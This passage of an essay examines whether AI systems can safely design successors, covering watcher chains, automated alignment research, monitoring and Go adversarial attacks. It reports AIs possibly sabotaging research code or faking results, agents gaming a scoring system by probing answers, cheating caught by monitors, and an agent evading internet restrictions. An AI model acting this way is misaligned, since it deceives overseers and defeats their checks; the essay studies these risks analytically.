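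So far, the first two abilities have appeared in the order Salib expects. He notes that GPT-4 could explain the risk, including the risk to AIs from other AIs, when it was not yet very good at machine-learning research. Later models are much better at that research, and they still do the design work that companies give them. Their compliance is only weak evidence against Salib, because his argument concerns AIs that pursue goals of their own, and present models may have none that a successor would threaten. But it does point to a practical difficulty, since a company that wants a better system can retrain a reluctant model or use another one.

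Salib argues that AIs might act together to prevent AI improvement. He thinks they could coordinate more easily than people do, since there may be very few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also stop people from building stronger systems by adding bugs to research code or producing false results. Salib presents this as a possible protection against reckless development, but for the people checking the research it would be sabotage, and they might not be able to tell it from sabotage with a worse motive.

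*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Each side may be right about some kinds of change. An AI takes little risk with its goals if it replaces one of its routines with a faster one that provably gives the same outputs, but much more if it retrains itself. An AI with a simple goal might also have less reason to hesitate, because that goal might be easier to pass on than complicated human values.

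An AI also could not safely try a change and undo it if its goals drifted. As Salib replied to a critic, the changed AI would want to keep its new goals. People outside the system can still restore the old version if they notice the drift.

Recognising that successors can be dangerous is also much easier than judging how dangerous a particular one is. An AI with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in their agents might accept Salib's whole argument and still approve a bad successor. Salib also excludes from his argument narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that are unaware of their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. Dewey's specialist in computer science and mathematics could be very similar to these systems.

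Finally, Salib's argument depends on alignment being harder for an AI than self-improvement. He reasons that there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned, so a designer will probably find an unaligned one first. That has been true of human designers, but an AI may have different strengths.

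## Would an AI that is good at designing AI also be good at aligning it?

Christiano did not expect a large gap between an AI's skill at designing AI and its skill at aligning it, though he allowed that one might come before the other. He reasoned in 2014 that the AI would be designing systems much like itself, so what it learned about why they worked would also help it understand itself.

### Christiano's argument for a small gap

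He made this argument in a few sentences of an online comment and left some of the steps unstated. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that is good at designing powerful AI understands why its designs are effective.
2. Its designs resemble it and rely on the same insights, so it also understands why it is effective itself.
3. If the AI is aligned, it wants to know what makes it pursue the right things, and the people who built it can explain this.
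4. An AI that understands why it is effective, and has both the wish and the help to understand its motivation, will probably come to understand it.
5. An AI that understands its own motivation can give a successor the same motivation.
6. Therefore, an aligned AI that is good at designing powerful AI will probably also be good at aligning it.

A large gap between an AI's ability to design AI and its ability to align it would require an AI that understands why it is so capable but can't work out why it chooses the right actions, even when people explain. Christiano thought this unlikely.

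The argument suits a trained network less well than an AI whose makers wrote down its goals and can point to them. The first premise isn't reliably true even of human designers, who often find that a new mix of data raises a model's scores without knowing why. An AI could work the same way and become an excellent designer with little more understanding than they have. The third premise has a similar weakness. OpenAI's staff could have told GPT-4o how they had trained it and what they had hoped for, but they released it without realising how strongly it had learned to flatter people.

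An AI would have some advantages over its makers in studying itself. It could run thousands of copies of itself, alter one part of each and compare the results, which neuroscientists can't do with brains. It may also need less understanding than the argument assumes. Developers already make models more honest or less sycophantic largely by trial and error, and an AI designer could do the same faster. How much this would help depends largely on whether trial and error works as well for alignment as for performance.

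### Fallenstein's chain of watchers

Fallenstein accepted Christiano's plan, given the right seed agent, largely because it keeps old versions running to oversee new ones. After the seed builds a better version, it watches that version work, including when the new version builds and watches versions of its own. The seed looks for reasoning it considers mistaken and for thoughts such as "let's deceive my predecessor". If it finds any, it can have the new version shut down and the fault repaired.

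Catching harmful faults in a successor asks less of an AI than getting every design right. Suppose that 5 per cent of new versions contain a harmful fault. The chance that at least one of 20 versions does is about 64 per cent. If each version catches 90 per cent of the harmful faults in its successor, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 9.5 per cent. A version might also check several generations of its descendants. If three versions independently checked each new one at the same catch rate, the chance would be about 0.1 per cent. But the checkers all descend from the seed AI, so they probably share any blind spot it has.

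The scheme therefore depends heavily on the seed. Fallenstein wanted assurance that the seed really pursues the goals people give it, and that it will reason correctly about surprising problems nobody has tested it on.

#### Whether the seed pursues its intended goals

Yudkowsky worried mainly about the seed's goals. Fallenstein was more hopeful, at least if the seed had a clean design. Such a system might keep its beliefs, reasoning methods and goals in separate parts of its memory. A person could then look at how the parts fit together and see that the system works towards whatever the part labelled "goals" contains.

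Developers have since turned to large neural networks, which have no separate store of goals that anyone knows how to read, so Yudkowsky's worry looks more serious now than it did in 2014. This also weakens the chain of watchers. Fallenstein thought a clean design was necessary because a watcher must be confident that its successor isn't working towards something hidden. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, but nobody can guarantee that the text includes everything that affects what they do.

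#### Fifty theorems

Fallenstein's own doubts were mostly about the seed's reasoning. Formal proof can give great confidence that a program meets its specification, but the seed would also have to do philosophy, for example to decide whether to adopt a new mathematical axiom, and no comparable method exists for that. Fallenstein thought it would be enough to trust the seed as much as we trust a team of very able people, without the certainty of a proof.

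Yudkowsky's test for such a system was whether it could produce fifty interesting theorems that leading mathematicians approved. Fallenstein understood him to think that this work was so hard and varied that it would probably expose any serious weakness in the system.

One reason for doubt is that the seed AI would face some problems that don't come up when it proves theorems about prime numbers, for example. If it values human lives, it might one day have to decide whether an exact computer simulation of a person counts as a life. It would also have to stop treating itself as separate from the world it reasons about, since a change to the machine it runs on could change its thinking.

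A weakness might also be too rare to show up in testing. By the rule of three, fifty successes with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, even on problems of the same kind as those tested. Or the seed might reason badly only when a much cleverer successor gives it an idea that no human tester would have thought of.

AI systems have proved more than fifty interesting theorems, and outside mathematicians have confirmed some of the best. Yet this year the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested concluded from a few failed experiments that a whole approach was hopeless. These agents ran on different models from those that produced the best-known proofs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an AI can become skilled at mathematics without being very good at judging evidence.

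Someone might object that we trust brilliant people with new problems after they do well on old ones, and should treat an AI the same way. Fallenstein replied that we have a lot of evidence that people cope with unfamiliar conditions. Natural selection may have produced this robustness separately from intelligence, in which case an AI could match our intelligence without being as robust.

Fallenstein could imagine better evidence than fifty theorems. Testers could give the system small versions of the problems that theorems leave out. They could also plant bad patterns of reasoning in its memory, then check whether it rejects them and withdraws any conclusions it has already drawn from them. If the system passed, and people understood its design well enough to expect the same reasoning in real use, they might reasonably trust it. Even then, Fallenstein had "a lingering fear" that the real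 world would differ too much from the tests.

A commenter, evidently Christiano, answered that these problems were all part of making good predictions, including predictions about the AIs one runs. He agreed with Yudkowsky that knowing the seed's goals was the main difficulty. He acknowledged that a system might predict well in some situations and badly in others, but saw no particular reason to expect this. He also thought the usual techniques could prevent it.

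He also wrote that he would not be surprised if AI took over the great majority of current AI research tasks long before it was broadly human-level. The two views are in some tension. An AI that does most AI research but falls short of people overall must be worse than they are at something, and that could well include predicting how a successor will behave among people.

### Which research AI speeds up first

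Even a modest difference between the two skills could matter if companies put both to work on a large scale. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, argues that the effort a company needs to spend on safety depends on which research AI automates first. Suppose that every four units of work on making AI more capable require one unit of work on making it safe. Without automation, the company should spend a fifth of its research budget on safety. If AI multiplies the output of capabilities research by *a* and that of safety research by *b*, the share becomes

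s = a / (a + 4b)

If AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, the company has to spend about 56 per cent of its budget on safety. If those figures are reversed, it has to spend less than 5 per cent. Few companies would choose to spend more than half of their research budget on safety, especially while AI was making capabilities research so much more productive.

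Cotton-Barratt expects capabilities research to speed up before safety research, because it is easier to measure. He thinks the danger will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, since AI could then be far better than people at some research and much less advanced at the rest. He expects the imbalance to shrink later, as AI systems come to understand safety well enough to judge it without a simple score. He isn't very confident about this, and people might still have to get through the dangerous period first.

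#### Experiment and argument

Safety research includes work of very different kinds. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classified research by how people judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | An example from AI design |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a score has improved | Making a training program run faster |
| Normal science | They examine the experiments, the mathematics and the predictions | Finding out whether a model trained to be honest about medicine is also honest about money |
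| Conceptual research | They think about the arguments | Deciding what evidence would show that a successor is safe |

Much capabilities research can be judged by whether a score improves. Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. But some alignment research is conceptual, and he thinks people have a much weaker record of judging that kind of work, given the history of philosophy and political debate.

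His plan is to automate the experimental work first and then use it to help with the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate AI work, for instance to find out when good performance on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks that they can't. This seems the most practical plan available, though people would still need some conceptual judgement to decide whether the experiments resembled the cases they cared about.

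In partial support of Christiano, Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best people, and notes that it would eventually have to align systems of its own. But people might still get little help from an AI with no competence gap, because it deliberately held back or because they couldn't tell its good work from its bad work well enough to reward the good.

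#### Whether philosophy will lag

Alignment research raises philosophical questions because it relies on concepts without clear boundaries. For example, an AI that changes a user's mind may have informed her or manipulated her. A designer needs some understanding of the difference to build a successor that informs people without manipulating them.

The computer engineer Wei Dai has long worried that AI will speed up technology much more than philosophy. He argues that developers can safely push AI much harder on technology, because technologists can catch their mistakes through experiments and philosophers have no comparable check. He also thinks companies will probably pay more for technical skill. In one online exchange, another researcher replied that AI may end up with a balance of skills similar to people's, because developers train it in ways that resemble how people acquired theirs.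 The researcher added that AI can learn from the large amount of philosophy on the internet, and that philosophy leaves more room for improvement because people are barely capable of it.

Dai conceded that AI might pick up philosophical ability as people did, for reasons nobody understands. But he asked how we would know whether an AI's philosophy was helping us or leading us astray. He thought it would probably be too late to stop if AIs overtook people in most fields while still doing philosophy badly, unless the AIs recognised their weakness and what it implied.

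Evidence from 2024 somewhat supports Dai's view. In a discussion of Cotton-Barratt's post, the commenter Will Aldred noted that OpenAI's o1 model had improved greatly in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, but much less in free-response writing. Assuming that a superintelligence was trying to do what people wanted, he estimated a 30 or 40 per cent chance that it would be good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophe without special effort by its developers.

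Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment requires only what he calls weak philosophical competence, which is skill at complex questions that have factual answers but that nobody can yet settle by experiment. One such question is whether a successor would do something that well-informed people would regard as terrible; questions about the foundations of ethics are of a different kind. Developers could train the skill on practice problems whose answers they already knew. This makes the task look more manageable, but it again raises Fallenstein's doubt about whether success on practice problems would carry over to the real one.

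### Putting AI to work on alignment

Researchers have begun to test how well AI does alignment research when the results can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. Suppose the weak model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and the strong one would reach 80 per cent if it trained on the true answers. If a method gets the strong model to 75 per cent using only the weak model's supervision, it achieves 15 of the possible 20 percentage points of improvement and scores 0.75.

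The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

Some of the agents' methods worked less well on other problems and models. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on new mathematics and programming problems. The best method worked on both, but the other failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's production models, to test a method that had earlier scored 0.78. It improved the result by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they asked the larger model for its preferences in the wrong way, and they didn't try the method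 that had scored 0.97.

The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In one case they changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. In the programming task they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they didn't need the weak model's supervision.

#### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten failures that other researchers already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small open model to behave better. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour,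 saw its score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. If a model is honest in 40 per cent of test cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. The agents had to improve on several tests of the same failure at once, and they never saw the test questions. They also couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model or noticeably damage the trained model's general abilities.

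The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the method that scored best also helped on a further test that the agents didn't know about. Selected methods still worked when Chen and colleagues applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also nearly always helped in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

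The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours each and never saw how their proposals scored, so they couldn't fix a promising idea that had a side effect. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and left the model's abilities intact. The agents could learn from about 150 attempts, and on average they took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human proposal.

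Picking the best of so many attempts also inflates the agents' results. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. That is far too little to explain a result like the one on deception, so the agents probably did find better methods. But the experiment doesn't show how they would compare with people who had the same chance to experiment.

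Chen and colleagues also started 30 searches from the human proposals, and these did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. People contributed mainly by choosing the failures and the tests. Wen and colleagues reached a similar view after their experiment, in which agents did much better when each began with a different, loosely described direction. They expect designing good measures to be the scarce skill in this kind of research.

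The agents usually kept to the rules. A monitoring system and a further AI review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those attempts was reported as a result. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that other agents might.

#### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

One part of the study is close to the situation Christiano and Fallenstein discussed. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by Epoch AI's general index. The early version had received some initial training relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but couldn't change the training method.

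In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's safety score to 65 per cent. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

This is encouraging for Christiano's side. A model corrected most of the measured faults in a slightly stronger model without having to explain how either worked. But the score came from the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve on, and it covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in a self-improvement cycle would receive.

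### Problems without a score

A company could have AI remove every failure it knows how to measure and still not know whether the successor is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that alignment research could go badly wrong in this way even if the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned with the company's final judgement of how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

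Nobody can directly measure whether a new AI system is aligned, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous system real opportunities to do harm. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately made deceptive. Experts then have to judge how much they can infer about the new system from the results. They can all make the same mistakes, and an AI that learns from their approval will learn those mistakes too.

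Even a large number of studies can be weak evidence if they might all rest on the same false assumption. Suppose a company thinks its new system is as likely to be deceptive as safe, and has ten studies of it. Each study would always clear a safe system and would clear a deceptive one half the time. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the system, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about one in 1,000. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten share a false assumption and would therefore clear any system. The chance of deception is then about 9 per cent, and ten more studies based on that assumption would hardly reduce it.

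Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, partly because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and can produce far more studies than anyone could read. AI may also make kinds of mistakes that human reviewers don't look for. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

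In most sciences, researchers eventually discover mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to give up the idea. But a company that wrongly trusted a dangerous AI might not get the chance to learn from its mistake.

None of this shows that AI would be bad at the unmeasured part of alignment. An AI might weigh correlated evidence better than any person. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test this, such as giving the AI research problems that people solved after its training data ended. Their argument shows only that high scores on known failures are weak evidence of that ability. Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they list unknown and rare failures as an unsolved problem.

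Even a failure that researchers can measure may show up only after a system has worked on its own for days. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were short. If each attempt took three days, five agents would need 90 days to make 150 attempts, slightly longer than the 12 weeks in which the toy model's AI builds its first successor. The company could run more attempts at once, but that would take much more hardware, which it could otherwise use to make its systems more capable.

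## When would human help still matter?

A participant in the 2014 thread, replying to Dewey, described one case in which advance work on stable self-improvement would be worthless. Suppose developers build an AI that is as capable as all the mathematicians who could have worked on the problem beforehand, and faster, and that it reached this level without improving itself. Suppose also that it has sound preferences about how to settle the problem, so any method of self-improvement it invents will serve the goals people meant it to have. Such an AI could do the mathematicians' work itself.

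Real projects will probably fail to meet at least one of these conditions. In the case Dewey had in mind, the AI is less capable than the mathematicians, so they may know an answer that it would not find in time.

If the AI is capable but not much faster than people, the work they do in advance saves time. Suppose the problem takes 20 years at human speed and people have solved half of it when the AI takes over. An AI that works at the same speed as people finishes ten years sooner than it otherwise would. One that works a hundred times as fast finishes only about five weeks sooner, which would matter only in a close race.

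If the AI became capable by improving itself, it may have had to approve its early successors before it knew how to judge them. If its goals changed during those early steps, a solution it finds later comes too late to prevent that. According to Fallenstein, Yudkowsky thought developers would probably use low-level self-improvement before reaching human-level AI. He compared it to programmers using a compiler, a program that translates their code into machine instructions, and to EURISKO, an early AI program that helped its own author, Douglas Lenat. AI now helps build AI, as he expected, but people still approve the new systems, so the AI has not yet had to solve the tiling problem. People need to keep the power to approve new systems until the AI can judge successors well.

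If the AI's preferences are unsound, a perfect solution to stable self-improvement could make things worse, because the AI would use it to keep the wrong goals. People would have to get the goals right first.

The 2014 case also assumes that people know the AI meets the conditions. If they can't tell, they need a way to check that doesn't depend on the AI's word, even if the AI in fact needs no help.

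### An answer prepared in advance

In Dewey's version of human help, people solve a problem beforehand and hand over the answer. This makes a difference only if people solve the problem in time, the AI can't solve it soon enough by itself, the answer fits the kind of AI that developers build, and the developers use it. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met, even when the others hold, the chance that the answer makes a difference is 1 in 16.

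The answer may not fit the AI, and this has proved to be a weakness. Dewey himself came to doubt that early advanced systems would resemble MIRI's formal models, and a theorem about agents that act on proofs is of little direct use to a neural network that doesn't work that way.

But people can sometimes build the answer into the system. Milawa checks a proof about each new verifier, but it needs no proof about the code that switches verifiers, because its programmers put that code in a layer that the verifiers can't change. This help lasts as long as the AI can't change that layer. If the AI has to apply the answer itself, it must be able to recognise that the answer is right, which may be easier than finding it. It must also keep using the answer when a shortcut would give better scores.

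### Explaining what the machine does not know

People can also explain things to an AI as it works. Christiano relied on this when he argued that an aligned AI could learn about its own motivation from the people who built it. This helps only if the people understand something the AI doesn't and the AI can use it.

Recent experiments suggest that both conditions can fail. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started some of their agents from human researchers' proposals, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction. An agent that can try 150 methods in two days soon makes up for a missing hint. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested received good criticism of their experiments, in this case from AI reviewers, but mostly responded by rewording their claims.

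Human help during a task must still be useful, since OpenAI's staff intervened in over half of the half-day tasks that their agents completed successfully. People can probably tell an AI most about things it can't find out by running an experiment. For instance, the staff who released GPT-4o presumably know why they gave their testers' doubts so little weight, and no benchmark records that reason.

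### Deciding what the work is for

An AI designer also needs to know what its successors are for and how much risk is acceptable. It can calculate how small the risk of each change must be to keep the total risk below 1 per cent. But nothing in computer science shows that 1 per cent is the right limit, or how to weigh a faster cure for some people against a danger to everyone.

A general model might predict quite accurately what most people would accept. Its predictions would help people prepare a decision but would not replace the decision itself. The people who bear the risk may disagree with each other, change their minds when they learn more, or object to a choice they had no part in. So people have a reason to keep making these decisions even if the AI becomes better than they are at predicting what people would accept. Human help with mathematics, by contrast, loses its value once the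 AI is better at mathematics.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argues that people will spend more of their time on such decisions. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and understanding the result well enough to be accountable for it. AI has made the writing much faster, but he thinks it was only about a third of the work. He expects AI researchers to make a similar shift, spending less time building systems and more time evaluating them.

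Narayanan considers evaluation very resistant to automation, but companies are already automating some of it. AI systems review most code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. Narayanan's argument is better read as a warning about automating evaluation badly. He calls automated peer review a trap, because researchers who let AI systems judge which papers are good would give up control over the direction of their field.

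People decide something only if they hear about it while the choice is still open and understand what they are choosing. A board that approves an AI's list of 500 changes has decided very little. That understanding can fade with disuse. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which someone gives AI the tasks she isn't yet good at and so loses what little skill she had. Comprehension audits might detect such a loss, but people would still have to do some of the work themselves to recover the skill.

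### A check that fails differently

A second checker helps by catching mistakes that the first one misses, and its overall skill may have little to do with how many of those it catches. Suppose an AI designer makes 100 mistakes and finds 90 of them when it reviews its work. A copy, which has the same blind spots, then finds one of the remaining ten. A human reviewer finds only 30 per cent of mistakes, but her chance of finding a mistake doesn't depend on whether the AI noticed it, so she finds three of the ten. She contributes more than the copy, although the copy is much better at finding mistakes overall. But if she caught only obvious mistakes, the AI would have caught them already and she would contribute nothing.

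*Scalable oversight at Resolution* applies this reasoning to research as a whole, arguing that human science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, not because individual scientists have excellent judgement. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did all the research on alignment, their errors would tend to coincide and this correction would break down.

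#### The search for a weakness in KataGo

The board game Go provides a real example of a check that failed in a different way. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one, and later programs became stronger still. KataGo, the strongest that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without ever exploiting the weaknesses that researchers found in 2022.

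In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

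The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a rule about passing, then looked for another attack using about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training.

The new attacking program was a poor player that amateurs could beat, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions, which can take over an hour a move, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and it often detected the danger only one move before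 it lost the ring.

One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy by studying the program's games. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

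The researchers didn't need to be better than KataGo at Go to find this weakness. They chose to look for its worst failures instead of measuring its average strength, and used a machine to search for them. Pelrine then understood the result well enough to use it. The human contribution was fairly small but essential, and a company could organise a similar search for faults in its own models.

Another ordinary Go program might have helped less, because several others have the same blind spot. People have since beaten at least four of them with the ring strategy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play training causes this. A program that trains only against itself may never face the moves that would expose its mistakes.

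#### Attempts to repair it

Knowing about the weakness did not make it easy to remove. The table shows how well three repairs worked against the attack they were meant to stop and against an attacker trained afterwards.

| Repair | The old attack | A newly trained attack | Positions KataGo examined per move against the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against passing early | Lost all 1,000 games | Won 95.7% | 4,096 |
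| Training on ring positions, up to December 2023 | Never won | Won 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost nearly every game | Won 81% | 512 |

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. A year later, the program was also vulnerable to a quite different attack, which led it to give away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo examined 512 positions a move. The developers added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but another ring attack then beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.

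Tseng and colleagues ran the nine rounds themselves, training an attacker and a defender in turn. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But the fresh attacker in the table, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defender, found another version of the ring attack. The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that too.

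People can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid the ring attack, but they can't explain it to KataGo, which learns only from games and positions. Thousands of examples didn't teach it the general idea. So people may understand a fault perfectly and have no way to pass that understanding on. A language model can at least read an explanation, though Kirgis and colleagues' agents show that it may not act on one.

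The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attack with a 65 per cent success rate won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version in March 2024, but only a single position was searched per move. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one newer attack as difficult for people to learn. More recently, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining two kinds of layer can handle circular patterns. To find out how well any such design resists attack, researchers need to train an attacker specifically against it.

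#### How far the example carries over

Checking is easier in Go than in AI design. A game of Go ends with a winner, so the ring attack's wins showed clearly that KataGo had a fault. KataGo also stayed the same while the researchers searched, and it had no hidden goal. An AI system with a goal of its own might behave well until the search was over, and there would be no final score to reveal this. However, a company can study its own model's weights, whereas Wang and colleagues found their attack without doing so.

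The difficulty of repair probably carries over better. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed an unusually easy setting in which to make an AI robust. The attacker has few legal moves, the aim is clear, and the program plays far better than any person. If a well-understood fault can survive repeated attempts to repair it there, a company shouldn't assume it can fix every fault its checkers find in a successor. If it can't fix one, an independent check would help only if the company was prepared not to use the successor.

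### Working together throughout

People could also take part in the whole process instead of checking finished designs. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, proposed making this the goal of AI research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to measure and train AI's skill at doing research with people as deliberately as they now train its ability to write code. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments, analyse failures and develop safety methods together. Weston and Foerster call this co-improvement because the people should become better researchers too.

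They claim that co-improvement would be faster and safer than having AI improve itself alone. They expect it to be faster because people and AI are currently good at different things and AI can't yet do all the research. They expect it to be safer because people would be present at every step and could steer the research. Their work is a position paper and includes no experiment comparing the two approaches. They also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, which makes the speed claim harder to sustain in the long run.

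For example, suppose that an AI working alone raises efficiency by 20 per cent in each cycle. With people's ideas it achieves 30 per cent, but their involvement adds two weeks. If the AI's own part of the cycle takes T weeks, joint work is faster when

ln 1.3 / (T + 2) > ln 1.2 / T

which holds when T is more than about 4.6 weeks. At 12 weeks, the team that includes people makes faster progress and is probably safer as well. At two weeks, a rival that leaves people out grows about 40 per cent faster.

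The obvious objection to co-improvement is therefore that a team that keeps people in the loop may lose to one that doesn't. In this example, it loses only after AI has become very fast, when mistakes are also likely to matter most. Weston and Foerster claim that joint research is quicker, and the objection fails for as long as that remains true.

The evidence on whether people add anything to a strong AI is mixed. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people working with a model answered fewer questions correctly than the model did alone. Go offers some evidence that people improve by working with AI. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July with a two-stone handicap. Some analysts had thought a person might need six stones. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said even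 three would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. Shin still needed the handicap, and he said he couldn't be confident of winning consistently with it.

Narayanan describes the same contest as a race between people with AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people with AI can win because, in most tasks, people are limited by their learning and tools, which AI can improve, rather than by their biology. He adds that winning will take policy and politics, so he isn't relying on speed alone.

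One team's measurements show that people have an advantage in reliability for now. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. A company could safely leave the first agent alone with the tasks it can do, but somebody would have to watch the second one all the time.

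Human help in joint work may matter most at the beginning. Issawiki contrasts two scenarios. In the first, people alone try to align an enormously capable system. In the second, people and fairly smart aligned AIs work together on a system that is only slightly more capable. All later work in the second scenario depends on the first few AIs being trustworthy, and people are best able to judge those.

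### Buying time

Extra time helps if people can use it to learn something they couldn't have learned at the faster pace. A team that doesn't know what to look for would have to spend that time finding out.

How a project slows down also matters. In the toy model in which a team needs two weeks for each check, a pause of three and a half weeks after the tenth improvement would let the team clear its queue. But the next two designs would arrive within about a week and a half of work resuming, before the team had finished checking the first of them. A single pause therefore achieves little unless people use it to make checking much faster. A lasting limit on the pace would let the team keep up. Saving small improvements for a batch reduces the speed of design by only about an eighth, but waiting for approval sacrifices more speed as design gets faster.

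In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole industry. As the news agency ANI reported that month, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Only the other two steps would protect a careful company from a less careful rival, and no company can take them alone.

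Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run had got round restrictions on its internet access, and that the company had paused other training of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the company now needs a reason to continue.

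A stricter arrangement would require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the next stage of training is safe enough. It would also let someone outside the company reject the argument, because a company judging its own case may be more easily convinced when a rival is catching up.

Governments have done less to set a pace. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The companies' commitments are voluntary, and the Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police". Trump also vowed never to "stifle" AI. Auditors could still make extra time more useful by finding out what companies do with it if they can publish their findings, but METR's examination of Anthropic showed that companies may not let them publish.
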